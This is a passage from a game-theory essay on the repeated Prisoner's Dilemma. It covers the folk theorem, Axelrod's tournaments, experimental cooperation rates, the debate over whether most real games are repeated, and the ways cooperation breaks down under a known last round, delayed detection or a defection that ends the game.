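S affects this condition but not the first. If S were −15 and the other payoffs stayed the same, mutual cooperation would still be an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.5, but it would be risk dominant only when δ is at least 0.9. At δ = 0.75, a player would have to be at least 80 per cent sure of the other to risk cooperating. Someone who might not survive being exploited even once is in this position and can reasonably refuse to go first, however much both sides would gain from cooperation.

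### The folk theorem

Constant cooperation and constant defection are only two of the equilibria. The folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew of it before anyone had published a proof, describes the rest. It applies when the same players meet round after round, there is no known last round, and each can see what the others did. If the players are patient enough, any set of average payoffs that some pattern of moves can produce can result from a subgame perfect equilibrium, provided each player gets more than he could guarantee himself with all the others against him. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player can guarantee himself 1 point a round by always defecting.

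James Friedman proved a version of the folk theorem in 1971 for payoffs that give every player more than he gets in an equilibrium of the stage game. In his proof, players deter deviation by threatening to return to that equilibrium, as in grim trigger. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended the result in 1986 to games in which players can push each other below the stage game's equilibrium payoffs, with a further technical condition for three or more players. Their extension adds nothing important for the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual defection is already the worst outcome one player can force on the other.

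Some of these equilibria are very unfair. Suppose the buyer and the dealer both leave full bags in odd months, but in even months the dealer leaves an empty bag while the buyer still leaves a full one. If either deviates, both defect forever. The dealer averages 4 points a month and the buyer 1.5. With δ at 0.9, the buyer should accept this. He is most tempted to cheat in odd months, when cheating would bring him 14 points in total and going along would bring him about 15.8. If both were patient enough, the dealer could in theory push the buyer's average down almost to 1 and raise his own to about 4.3. Bargaining determines which of these arrangements they end up with.

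The theorem predicts little because it allows so many outcomes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, for any rate of mutual cooperation from zero to 100 per cent there is an equilibrium in which players cooperate at that rate. The theorem is consistent with two firms keeping prices high for ten years or undercutting each other from the first day. Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011) quotes Fudenberg and Maskin's 1993 concession that "the theory does not make sharp predictions". Economists have often narrowed the predictions by assuming, without support from the theorem, that players will settle on an equilibrium that is as good as possible for all of them.

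Experimenters can test one firm prediction of the theory, that selfish players can't sustain constant mutual cooperation if δ is below (T − R)/(T − P).

### Axelrod's tournaments

In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1980) reported on a tournament between computer programs, most of them submitted by experts in game theory. Each of the 14 entries played the repeated game against all the others, and tit for tat, one of the simplest, got the highest total score. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, which tit for tat also won. He attributed its success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates at once, it forgives as soon as the opponent cooperates again, and opponents can easily work out what it is doing. Tit for tat can't outscore the opponent it is facing, since it never defects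 more often than that opponent does, but it wins tournaments because it and most of its opponents score well together.

Later work has made tit for tat look less special. In a rerun about twenty years later that stayed close to Axelrod's rules, it came fourteenth out of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) describes a reconstruction using the original Fortran programs, in which tit for tat won again. But the original field turned out to be especially favourable to it, and new strategies had trouble beating it as long as the old entries made up most of the competition. A more practical weakness is that tit for tat handles mistakes badly. If two tit-for-tat players each make an occasional error, they keep retaliating for it, and over a long game they average 2.25 points a round, the same as if both had chosen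 by coin toss. With the payoffs used here, a more generous version that ignores a quarter of the opponent's defections does better when errors are rare. No strategy does best against every field, so winning a tournament is weak evidence of how a person should treat a particular rival.

### Repeated play in the laboratory

Experimenters end the repeated game at random and tell the players the probability of another round, which serves as δ. In the first such experiments, published by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan in 1978, raising this probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 increased first-round cooperation only from 19 to 36 per cent. But the subjects played against a programmed strategy and had only one repeated game at each probability to learn from. They also weren't paid in proportion to their points.

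Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, corrected these faults. He had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play each other for money, in up to ten repeated games at each setting and never with the same partner twice. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after every round to decide whether the game continued, which it did with a probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. Raising this probability also makes games longer on average, and people might cooperate more just because a game is long. Games in the other sessions therefore had fixed lengths of one, two or four rounds, matching the average lengths with the die. The table shows cooperation in the first round, leaving out the first three games at each setting, when students were still learning.

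| Expected number of rounds | Random ending | Known ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 31% | 13% |
| 4 | 46% | 35% |

Each row compares games with the same expected number of rounds, so the gaps in the second and third rows come from players not knowing which round will be the last. Across all rounds of the games with random endings, players cooperated 9 per cent of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27 per cent when the chance was 1/2, and 37 per cent when it was 3/4.

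Dal Bó also tested the grim-trigger condition with two sets of payoffs. T was 100 points and S was 10 in both games. In the first, R was 65 and P was 35, so the threshold was 35/65, or 0.54. In the second, R was 75 and P was 45, so the threshold was 25/55, or 0.45. A continuation probability of 1/2 falls between the two, so mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium only in the second game. Both players cooperated in 3 per cent of the rounds of the first game and 19 per cent of the rounds of the second, even though mutual cooperation was worth 30 points more than mutual defection in both. In single rounds, the students in the second game cooperated slightly less than the others, so the difference wasn't simply due to their being more cooperative people.

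Nineteen per cent is still low for an outcome that was better for everyone and also an equilibrium. Part of the reason is that cooperation in that game was risk dominant only from δ = 0.67. Expectations also mattered, as they should in a stag hunt. When the continuation probability was 1/2, students who had just played single rounds cooperated 15 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for those who had just played with a continuation probability of 3/4.

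Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey pools data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices. The percentages below are first-round cooperation rates, grouped by the two conditions.

| | First repeated game | Seventh | Fifteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is not risk dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
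| Cooperation is risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Repetition increases cooperation much more once people have experience, mainly because they learn to defect when the conditions for cooperation are poor. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted equations to these data. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the equations imply that in their first game, 56 per cent of subjects cooperate in the first round at δ = 0.75, compared with 43 per cent when there is only a single round. By the fifteenth game, the figures are 64 and 10 per cent. Subjects' inexperience probably explains much of the weak effect in the 1978 experiment.

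Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as they do in single rounds. Even where it was both, they didn't always cooperate much, and rates were high only where a player needed very little confidence that the other would cooperate. In one experiment with a continuation probability of 0.875 and small losses from being exploited, 86 per cent cooperated at the start of the seventh game. In another, with payoffs equivalent to T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −15, cooperation was very low even though the continuation probability of 0.75 was well above the equilibrium threshold. These results count against the assumption that players will find the best available equilibrium.

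One or both of the survey's authors also worked on the papers that supplied 73 per cent of the subjects, but they report that their main results hold in the other researchers' data alone. A more serious limit is that the subjects knew the chance of another round and saw every past move without error, while two firms or two governments usually have to guess whether they will deal with each other again and what the other side has done.

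Always defecting, grim trigger and tit for tat account for most of what people did in these experiments. Unconditional cooperation was rare. Subjects were also 12 percentage points more likely to open a game by cooperating if their previous partner had opened that way, even though they were usually now playing somebody else. Players in a stag hunt would do the same if they were learning how many others they could trust.

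Kindness seems to matter less in repeated games than in single rounds. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite an experiment by Anna Dreber and colleagues in which subjects played repeated games and also chose how much money to give a stranger who could do nothing in return. The more generous subjects cooperated more in games where cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium, but no more than others in games where it could. Most subjects said they were trying to earn the most points in the long run. If that is generally why people cooperate in repeated games, these results may apply to managers and ministers better than results from single rounds, since an official with no sympathy for a rival can still want the rival's cooperation next year.

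## The argument that most real games are repeated

Anyone who models a price war or an arms race as a single round will predict that both sides defect. The usual objection to this prediction has five steps:

1. Most situations with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma recur between the same players, or take place in front of people who will deal with the players later.
2. The players don't know which round will be the last, and they care enough about later rounds.
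3. Each can see what the other did.
4. The game therefore has equilibria in which both cooperate.
5. People can find their way to one of those equilibria.

If all five hold, mutual defection is the wrong default prediction, and anyone who uses the single-round model has to show that the players have no later dealings.

### Who makes the argument

Axelrod's tournaments are the usual evidence for the last step of the argument, because tit for tat did well without agreement between the players. The economist Ken Binmore treats social life as one long repeated game, in which norms of fairness select one equilibrium from many. *How We Frame Negotiations Matters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the first step in its strongest form, "There are no one-shot games in life". It also repeats a claim that endless repetition makes cooperation dominant. This is wrong, because a player who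 faces a constant defector still does best by defecting.

Aleatha Parker-Wood is more cautious and doesn't say which kind of game is more common. *One-Shot vs. Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schneier, 2013) quotes her view that many social problems arise between people who believe they are in a one-shot game and people who believe they are in a repeated one. Either group may be mistaken. She points out that shaming and ostracism only work on someone who will reappear, and that someone who can hide in a large population can act as if each dealing were the last.

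Constantin, in *Don't Shoot the Messenger*, gives an example from war. Killing an enemy soldier brings an army closer to victory, but killing a messenger shows the enemy that it can't safely make treaties with that army. Even armies trying to destroy each other have later dealings to protect. Constantin also reports a friend's guess about why educated people think of the one-shot game first, in a passage that Abram Demski quotes in the LessWrong post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*. The friend blamed the decades of nuclear threat, and the passage adds that theorists first formalised game theory with nuclear war in mind. This history is doubtful, because John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the founding book of game theory in 1944, before anyone had used an atomic bomb, and Flood and Dresher's first test of the dilemma lasted a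 hundred rounds.

### Choosing between good equilibria

Demski accepts the argument and asks which game the players face instead. He lists four things that can turn an apparent Prisoner's Dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt: repetition, reputation, enforceable contracts, and players who know a lot about how the others think. In each case there is a good equilibrium and a bad one, and no single player can move everyone to the good one.

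He then argues that "stag hunt" is still too simple, because a repeated dilemma has many good equilibria and the players disagree about which is best. He illustrates this with two friends who want to meet at a pub. Alice values an evening at the Xavier twice as much as one at the Yggdrasil, Bob has the opposite preference, and company makes the evening ten times as valuable to both of them.

| | Bob goes to the Xavier | Bob goes to the Yggdrasil |
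|---|---|---|
| **Alice goes to the Xavier** | 20, 10 | 2, 2 |
| **Alice goes to the Yggdrasil** | 1, 1 | 10, 20 |

Meeting at either pub is an equilibrium, and no other outcome is better for both people. But if each insists on the pub they prefer, they will drink alone. Textbooks call this game the Battle of the Sexes, and Demski renamed it the Schelling Pub game, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

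The same disagreement can arise in a repeated dilemma. Alice might cooperate only two-thirds of the time and threaten to defect forever unless Bob cooperates every time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if he complies, she averages about 3.7 points a round and he averages 2. Bob would get only 1 from mutual defection, so if he is patient he should accept. But he could make the same threat to her, and if both do so and neither gives way, they will defect forever, although both wanted to cooperate on some terms.

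How bad this is depends on what happens when both give way. Suppose the buyer and the dealer in Hofstadter's forest each have two plans. A player who insists leaves an empty bag every second month and defects forever if the other ever does the same. A player who gives way always leaves a full bag and puts up with an empty one every second month. If the two are patient, their average payoffs per month are roughly these:

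| | Other gives way | Other insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Give way** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 4 |
| **Insist** | 4, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

This is the payoff order of Chicken. Each player does best by convincing the other that he won't back down, but both lose if both succeed. So a pair can escape the Prisoner's Dilemma in the monthly exchange and still face a game of Chicken over the terms.

Demski suggests some ways to soften this contest. A player has no reason to punish a partner for cooperating more than he demanded, so two players who are unsure of each other's demands can both try cooperating a lot. They can also avoid grim trigger, which leaves no room for experiment. But a player who accepts any improvement on mutual defection will end up accepting bad terms. Demski proposes a middle course in which a player holds a standard of fairness and cooperates somewhat less with a partner who offers worse than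 that, without ending cooperation. Two players with different standards will then lose part of the possible gain, but less of it the closer their standards are.

He concludes that most collective action problems are bargaining problems. Once people agree on a solution, social norms or a government can usually enforce it, but agreement gets harder with more parties. The RAND experiment partly supports him. Alchian and Williams often failed to cooperate because they disagreed about how to divide the gains. Real partners seldom have equal stakes, but most experiments since have used equal payoffs, which make "both cooperate every time" an obvious answer and leave little to bargain about.

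One reviewer of the post tried it on five examples from Wikipedia's article on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Example | Do the players meet repeatedly? | Reviewer's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Climate negotiations | Yes | Bargaining fits well |
| Personal relationships | Yes | Bargaining fits well |
| Cold War nuclear arms race | Yes | Bargaining fits well |
| Doping in sport | Yes, though past rounds are hard to read | Bargaining fits the making of the rules, but not an athlete's choice |
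| Advertising by rival firms | Yes | The Prisoner's Dilemma fits better |

The reviewer counted this as four out of five and took it as support for the "most" in Demski's title. Counting doping was generous, and the reviewer first considered giving it half a point. Five famous examples are also a poor sample. All five pass the first step of the argument, but at least one fails the last step. Advertising is the most informative case, because the firms meet repeatedly and can see each other's advertisements, but the law generally forbids them to collude, so they cannot easily negotiate an end to heavy spending.

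### How many games recur

Nobody has counted real games, and whether most of them are repeated would depend on whether one counted interactions or partners. Suppose a man buys bread from the same baker 300 times a year and makes one purchase from each of 30 strangers. Ten out of eleven of his purchases belong to a repeated game, but he deals with 30 of his 31 trading partners only once.

Weighting the games by their stakes may give yet another answer, since the same man might buy a house from a stranger for more than he will spend on bread in his life. Unusual stakes also matter within a lasting relationship. Suppose the buyer and the dealer play grim trigger with a δ of 0.75. Cheating in an ordinary month gains 2 points at once and loses 2 points in every later month, and those later losses are worth 6 points today. If one month's exchange is unexpectedly more than three times the usual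 size, cheating gains more than 6 points at once and is the better choice, even if the two have dealt honestly for years and expected to continue.

In Parker-Wood's example, a chief executive who can make enough money to retire at once may take it and leave, even if nobody will ever hire him again. A reader of Schneier's blog added that in such cases the defection itself ends the game. Only an executive who takes as much as possible can afford to leave, while one who takes a reasonable salary has to keep dealing with the same people. Whether the game is one-shot or repeated depends on the executive's choice, so an observer couldn't have classified it beforehand. Another reader objected that the executive still has to face his family, friends and business associates, which is true but deters him only if they mind what he did.

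Lasting relationships are also easier to notice. Suppose that every day one relationship begins that will last a day and another that will last a hundred days. On a given day, about a hundred long relationships will be in progress for each short one, even though people start equal numbers of both. Cheating also ends many relationships early, so people who would have been honest anyway are overrepresented in old ones. Two business partners who have treated each other well for thirty years are therefore weak evidence that the prospect of future business made them behave well.

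The first step is easier to defend for states and large firms than for individuals. There are only about two hundred states, and none can move away from its neighbours. A few large firms often share a market for decades. Writers on arms races and price wars usually have these players in mind, and the claim that most games recur is plausible for such players even without a count. The claim is weakest for rare decisions with very high stakes.

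### Mortality and the last round

A second reviewer of Demski's post, AllAmericanBreakfast, objected that human beings die, so every game between them has a maximum number of rounds, and backward induction from that maximum leads to defection in every round. On this view, the argument from repetition applies only to players who might live forever, or to "superrational" players, who assume that everyone else reasons exactly as they do. The reviewer suggested that governments and companies might count as players without a fixed lifespan.

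Vanessa Kosoy replied that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the number of rounds is finite but unknown, as when there is a fixed chance after each round that the game will end. She added that if the number is known but very large, cooperating is at least close to an equilibrium, in the sense that nobody can gain more than a tiny share of the total payoff by deviating. Nash had said much the same about the RAND experiment in 1950. The reviewer accepted both points.

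The first point doesn't fully answer the objection, because a fixed chance of ending after each round sets no maximum number of rounds, while human lives do have a limit. The second point deals with this limit. Suppose the buyer and the dealer value all months equally, have an 80 per cent chance each month of continuing to the next, and know that they will certainly stop after month 100. Both play grim trigger. The best deviation is to cheat in month 100, which gains 2 points, but the chance of getting that far is about one in four billion. At the start, the deviation is therefore worth about half a billionth of a point, compared with an expected 15 points from the whole arrangement, which is too little to affect most people's plans.

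The near-equilibrium reply works because the last round is far away and improbable. It fails for a minister who has lost an election or a shop that is about to close, because they gain the full 2 points from a final defection. People may also act on a guess about when the game will end. Duffy and colleagues found that cooperation with their grim-trigger robots fell as the rounds went by, although the chance of another round was always the same and cooperation should, in theory, have stayed constant. They suggest that some subjects were "sniping", or defecting in the round they guessed would be the last. An end that players can see, or think they can see, is therefore a stronger objection to the argument than mortality in general.

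The players must also care enough about later rounds. With the payoffs used here, constant mutual cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.5. A shopkeeper whose customers have a 40 per cent chance of returning is in a repeated game, but if the customers can also cheat, selfish players are predicted to act as they would in a single round. The argument therefore needs a stronger claim than "most games are repeated".

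### Seeing defections and reaching agreement

The third step, that each player can see what the other did, fails for some games that go on for years, such as between athletes who dope or firms that give secret discounts. An audience doesn't always help either, because onlookers punish a defector only if they can identify him and have something to withhold from him, which is Parker-Wood's point about anonymity and large populations. They may also blame the wrong person, since someone who defects in retaliation can look the same as someone who defects first.

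If the first three steps hold and δ is high enough, the fourth follows from the folk theorem, which guarantees cooperative equilibria. The fifth step is much less certain. Even among the experienced subjects in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, only about half opened by cooperating when mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium. Unlike most firms and states, those subjects also usually had the same payoffs as their partners, so they had little to bargain over.

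The argument is a good objection to inferring mutual defection from the payoffs of one round alone. It gives much less support to predicting cooperation, because the players may distrust each other, miss each other's defections or disagree over terms. A modeller who drops the single-round prediction needs to know the discount factor δ, what the players can observe and what each of them wants before making a new one.

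### Cooperation with strangers

The argument also has an evolutionary version, which covers games that people play only once. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of tipping in a foreign restaurant you don't plan to revisit. The law doesn't require a tip, the waiter isn't a relative, and nobody you know is watching. *Humans expect generosity* reports that people cooperate about half the time in one-shot games or the first round of repeated ones, somewhat above the average for the one-shot sessions in Mengel's data. The evolutionary explanation is that our ancestors lived in small groups, where they kept meeting the same people, and so acquired a habit of cooperating that persists in cities and laboratories.

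Edward Hagen and Peter Hammerstein discussed this explanation in 2006 as the "misapprehension hypothesis", and others call it the mismatch hypothesis. Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich had objected to it in 2003, drawing on ethnography and experiments, but Hagen and Hammerstein found their objections unconvincing. People do distinguish between the two kinds of game, which is an obvious difficulty for the hypothesis. The students in Dal Bó's experiment, for example, cooperated far more often at the start of a repeated game than in a single round, and this gap would not exist if people simply mistook every game for a repeated one.

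Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters*, offer a version of the argument that can handle this difficulty. People can often tell that a meeting is probably the only one, they argue, but they can't be certain while both parties are alive. Mistaking a repeated game for a one-shot game can also lose a player far more than the opposite mistake. Suppose a stranger plays tit for tat and δ would be 0.9 if the two met again. If they never meet again, cooperating earns 3 instead of 5, a loss of 2 points. If they do, cooperating throughout earns 30 and defecting throughout earns 14, a gain of 16. Cooperating is therefore better on average if the chance of meeting again is above one in nine. Someone who is 85 per cent sure of never seeing the stranger again should still cooperate, at least if the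 stranger is likely to reciprocate.

They tested the idea by simulating populations of 500 agents. Agents were paired at random, and each pair played either a one-shot or a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Before choosing, each agent received a cue, a number that tended to be higher in repeated games. The cue's ranges in the two kinds of game overlapped, so it was never conclusive. An agent could then play tit for tat or defect in every round. Agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, with some mutation, and the process ran for 10,000 generations.

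In one set of simulations, the agents drew the best conclusion they could from the cue, and selection acted on how often they cooperated when they believed the game was one-shot, where the standard advice is never to cooperate. In the other set, agents always defected if they believed the game was one-shot, and selection acted on how much evidence they needed before believing it. Across the simulations, one-shot games made up 10 to 90 per cent of the total, repeated games lasted 2 to 100 rounds on average, and a favour gave the recipient 1.5 to 10 times what the giver lost. Under many of these conditions, selection produced agents that often cooperated even when the cues indicated a one-shot game.

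In *Study: Generosity emerges from evolution of cooperation* (2011), a press release from the University of California, Santa Barbara, John Tooby, one of the four researchers, drew the broad conclusion that people who help only when they can see a gain "do worse than those who ...". However, the simulated agents had only two plans to choose from, which turned out to matter a great deal.

Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, reran Delton and colleagues' simulations with different strategies. With tit for tat and constant defection, his results were similar to theirs. When he replaced constant defection with a repentant strategy, which defects in the first round and cooperates afterwards, one-shot cooperation became less common. In a third version, agents who expected a one-shot game defected in the first round, cooperated in the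 second, and then kept cooperating until the other player defected. Zefferman also started 5 per cent of the population with tit for two tats, which defects only after the other player defects twice in a row. One-shot cooperation almost disappeared, and agents came to defect in the first round even when the cue strongly suggested a repeated game.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, any player can defect once against tit for two tats and still have mutual cooperation from the second round onwards. At δ = 0.75, this earns 5 + 9 = 14 points, compared with 12 for cooperating from the start.

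Zefferman also examined the case most favourable to Delton's theory, in which agents have no cue. Of the 250 conditions that Delton and colleagues had considered plausible, one-shot cooperation was risk dominant in 65 per cent when the alternative was constant defection, in 42 per cent when the alternative was the repentant strategy, and in none of them in the third version.

He prefers a different explanation, that people evolved to learn the norms of the society they grew up in. Repeated games have many equilibria, so different societies settled into different ones, and a newcomer did better by copying the neighbours than by always cooperating. As evidence, he cites experiments in which rates of cooperation varied widely between societies and depended more on their way of life, such as how much their members traded in markets, than on individual differences. If groups with more cooperative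 norms also outcompeted others, those norms would have spread.

Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied that one-shot cooperation doesn't need such a complicated explanation. They give the example of a man you meet at an airport and will probably never see again. You lose little by treating him well, but you could lose a lot by treating him badly if you do meet again. Zefferman's simulations included the same difference in losses, though, so it can't settle the dispute alone. His results have the same weakness as theirs, since he too chose the strategies that the agents could use. His results support his claim that the outcome depends on which strategies are present, but they don't rule out Delton's account for a population in which people rarely forgave a first offence.

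Zimmermann and Efferson make a different criticism. They find that once the agents' psychology is specified fully enough for selection to act on it, selection leads to what an unbiased, rational agent would do. The traveller who cooperates because there is a 15 per cent chance of another meeting has weighed the odds correctly, so his behaviour is not evidence of an ancient bias. They also object that the agents are too rigid, because an agent who discovers that a relationship will last can't change its plan. *Super-additive cooperation* raises a further problem for both sides. It reports that when people can choose how much to help, not just whether to, neither repetition nor competition between groups reliably supports cooperation by itself.

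It is therefore uncertain how much of the cooperation in one-shot games comes from a history of repeated ones.

### Views on which repetition matters less

Some critics think real choices seldom have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma even within one round. The model gives each player exactly two options, while real people can usually also leave, ask a question or propose a trade. One reader of Demski's post suggested people see the dilemma everywhere because it is the only game whose name they know. Another observed that even saying "good job, thanks" after an exchange adds something of value that the model leaves out. Binmore's account of utility supports these critics, since it implies that anyone who knowingly cooperates in a single round was never in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

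If these critics are right, we don't need the prospect of future rounds to explain cooperation in real life. We can compare the two views by looking at what people do when they know a relationship is about to end. People who cooperated only for the sake of later rounds should stop, while people who were in a stag hunt, or who liked each other, should carry on. Alchian and Williams stopped in the last two rounds, but many travellers leave tips on the last day of a holiday. A modeller therefore has to check the payoffs as well as the number of rounds.

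Others defend the one-shot game by denying that it was ever meant to describe real interactions. Decision theorists use it to test theories of rational choice. It is one of the simplest cases in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than they could have been, so any theory of how rational people should act has to cover it. Economics teachers use it because many students wouldn't otherwise believe that self-interest could lead to a result everybody regrets, and one example is enough to prove that it can.

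Neither of these uses depends on how often the game occurs, and adding rounds would only make the example harder to follow. But this defence does not cover using the single round to explain why two particular states armed or why two particular firms cut their prices. The philosophers Robert Northcott and Anna Alexandrova object to this kind of use, arguing that the Prisoner's Dilemma has explained very little about actual events.

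## When repetition fails to help, and splitting a decision into steps

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, a player who defects against grim trigger gains 2 points immediately but loses future cooperation with a present value of 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18 points. Selfish players therefore have ample reason to cooperate. They lose that reason if there are no later rounds, if the stakes in one round are unusually high, if the partner learns of the defection too late, or if the defection leaves the partner unable to respond.

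### A known last round

Suppose the buyer and the dealer in Hofstadter's forest know that they will make exactly three monthly exchanges. In the third month, neither has future trade to protect, so both leave empty bags, whatever happened before. In the second month, both know that the other will cheat in the third even if they are honest now, so they have no reason to be honest and both cheat. The same reasoning applies to the first month. Each ends up with 3 points instead of the 9 that three honest exchanges would have given.

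This reasoning is called backward induction, and in principle it works just as well for a thousand rounds. Patience doesn't help, because nothing in the later rounds depends on what the players do now.

Backward induction requires much more of the players than the dominance argument does. A suspect in a single round only has to know his own payoffs. A buyer who cheats in the first month because of backward induction has to believe that the dealer will cheat in the second month regardless, and that the dealer expects him to do the same in the third. Over a hundred rounds, the chain of beliefs about beliefs becomes very long.

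David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a small doubt can break this chain. Suppose the buyer thinks the dealer either plays tit for tat or cheats every month. The buyer can cheat throughout, or he can start honestly and switch to cheating in the last month, or sooner if the dealer cheats him. Over three months against tit for tat, the honest start earns 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 points, while cheating throughout earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. Against a dealer who always cheats, the honest start earns 2 points instead of 3. The buyer should therefore start honestly if he thinks the chance of tit for tat is better than one in five. Over a hundred months, if he values them all equally, any chance better than one in 199 is enough.

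A selfish dealer can work this out too. If he cheats early, he reveals that he isn't a tit-for-tat player, and the buyer will cheat from then on. He does better by playing tit-for-tat until near the end. Kreps and his colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt, but not on the length of the game. So even two selfish players will cooperate in most rounds if the game is long enough.

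Kreps and his colleagues explain how cooperation can survive a known last round, but their result depends on what the players suspect each other of. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that a small doubt of a suitable kind can support almost any outcome that the folk theorem allows, so a modeller can't predict cooperation without knowing what the players suspect.

The evidence partly supports backward induction. The mathematician Howard Raiffa tried the game informally at about the same time as Flood and Dresher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects followed the argument. In 2018 Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel combined data from earlier experiments on games of known length with a new experiment. They found that people learn to cooperate up to a certain round and then defect for the rest of the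 game. With experience, pairs that cooperate at all tend to stop a little earlier in each new game, as backward induction would suggest. But the payoffs and the number of rounds strongly affect how many people cooperate at the start, and neither should matter to selfish players who reason all the way back from the last round.

Backward induction thus describes how play shifts with practice better than it describes how novices play. A firm leaving a market or a minister leaving office is usually reaching the end of that particular game for the first time, so both may behave more like novices. Their partners then have some protection against defection in the earlier rounds but very little in the last one.

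The unravelling also requires the last game to have only one equilibrium. Suppose the buyer and the dealer will finish with a stag hunt, with payoffs of 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. They can agree to cooperate in the stag hunt if nobody has cheated before it, and to defect otherwise. Cheating in the last month of the forest exchange then gains 2 points but loses 4 in the next game, or 3.6 when discounted at δ = 0.9. Partners who know when their contract ends may therefore cooperate until the last day if they will need each other's trust in something else afterwards.

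### One unusually large round

At δ = 0.75, cheating became worthwhile when a surprise round was more than three times the normal size. At δ = 0.9, the round has to be more than nine times the normal size, because a cheat gains 2 points for each multiple of the normal stakes but loses a fixed 18.

If the players see a large round coming, cooperation can break down before it arrives. Suppose both know that month ten will have twenty times the normal stakes, and expect to cheat each other then and never cooperate again. Month ten is in effect their last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in month nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month. They can avoid this by agreeing that cheating in month ten won't count as an offence. They then lose the gains from cooperation only in that month.

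Firms that collude on prices can take the less drastic step of lowering their agreed price to reduce the temptation to undercut each other. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner argued in 1986 that firms may have to do this during a boom, because undercutting a rival pays best when demand is unusually high. The buyer and the dealer could likewise reduce the temptation by exchanging less than the full amount in month ten.

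### Late or uncertain detection

Suppose the dealer can't tell that a bag was empty until L rounds later. A buyer who cheats gets T in each of those rounds and P in every round after that. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is no better than honesty if

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.5.

When L is 1, the dealer responds in the next round, which gives the ordinary grim-trigger condition. At δ = 0.9, cooperation survives a delay of six rounds but not seven. Honesty is worth 30 points, while cheating is worth about 28.7 with a six-round delay and about 30.9 with a seven-round delay.

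The next table shows how patience affects both the size of round and the delay that cooperation can survive.

| δ | Largest surprise round, as a multiple of normal stakes | Longest delay before detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 round |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 rounds |
| 0.9 | 9 | 6 rounds |
| 0.95 | 19 | 13 rounds |
| 0.99 | 99 | 68 rounds |

Annual checks of each other's books are therefore too infrequent to deter cheating between two firms that deal monthly at δ = 0.9, because a firm that starts cheating just after an inspection has twelve months to profit. Quarterly checks would be enough.

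Players often never find out for certain what the others did. Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled this problem in 1984 with firms that restrict their output to keep the price up. Each firm sees the market price but not what its rivals produce, so a low price may mean that a rival has cheated or that customers are buying less. The firms respond to any price below a certain level by producing as much as ordinary competitors would for a fixed time, and then restrict output again. Price wars therefore break out now and then even though no firm has cheated. All the firms understand this, but they have to fight anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each could cheat safely.

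The same idea works with the standard payoffs. Suppose two players see only a common signal, which is bad 5 per cent of the time when both cooperate and 50 per cent of the time when one of them defects. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is still an equilibrium if both defect forever after the first bad signal, but the game is worth only about 23.8 points to each player instead of 30. Four rounds of mutual defection after each bad signal are enough to deter cheating and raise that value to about 27.3 points, but three rounds are slightly too few.

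If cheating raised the chance of a bad signal only from 5 to 15 per cent, even permanent punishment would not deter it. A cheat would gain 2 points and lose only about 1.2 from the higher chance of punishment. An observer who sees two firms in a price war therefore can't conclude that one of them cheated, or that they weren't trying to cooperate.

### A defection that ends the game

In all these calculations, the defector's future is worse because the other player survives and stops cooperating. But some defections leave the other player with no way to punish them, as when a business partner empties the firm's accounts and takes its customers, or a state conquers its neighbour.

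Let X be what the defector gets in every later round. If X is less than R, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − X). The threshold is 0.5 when X is 1, as before, but rises to 0.67 when X is 2 and about 0.95 when X is 2.9. If X is 3 or more, the defector gets the temptation payoff and then does at least as well in every later round as he would have by cooperating, so no amount of patience can sustain cooperation. For example, if X is 4 and δ is 0.9, defecting is worth 5 + 36 = 41 points, compared with 30 for cooperating.

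When X is greater than R, patience makes defection more attractive, because a patient player cares more about the years after he has won. Two far-sighted governments that each believe they could conquer the other permanently and with little loss are therefore in more danger than two short-sighted ones. People disagree about whether AGI (AI that can replace human thought in most or all economically important tasks) would let whoever built it first end a race this way.

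### Dividing a large decision

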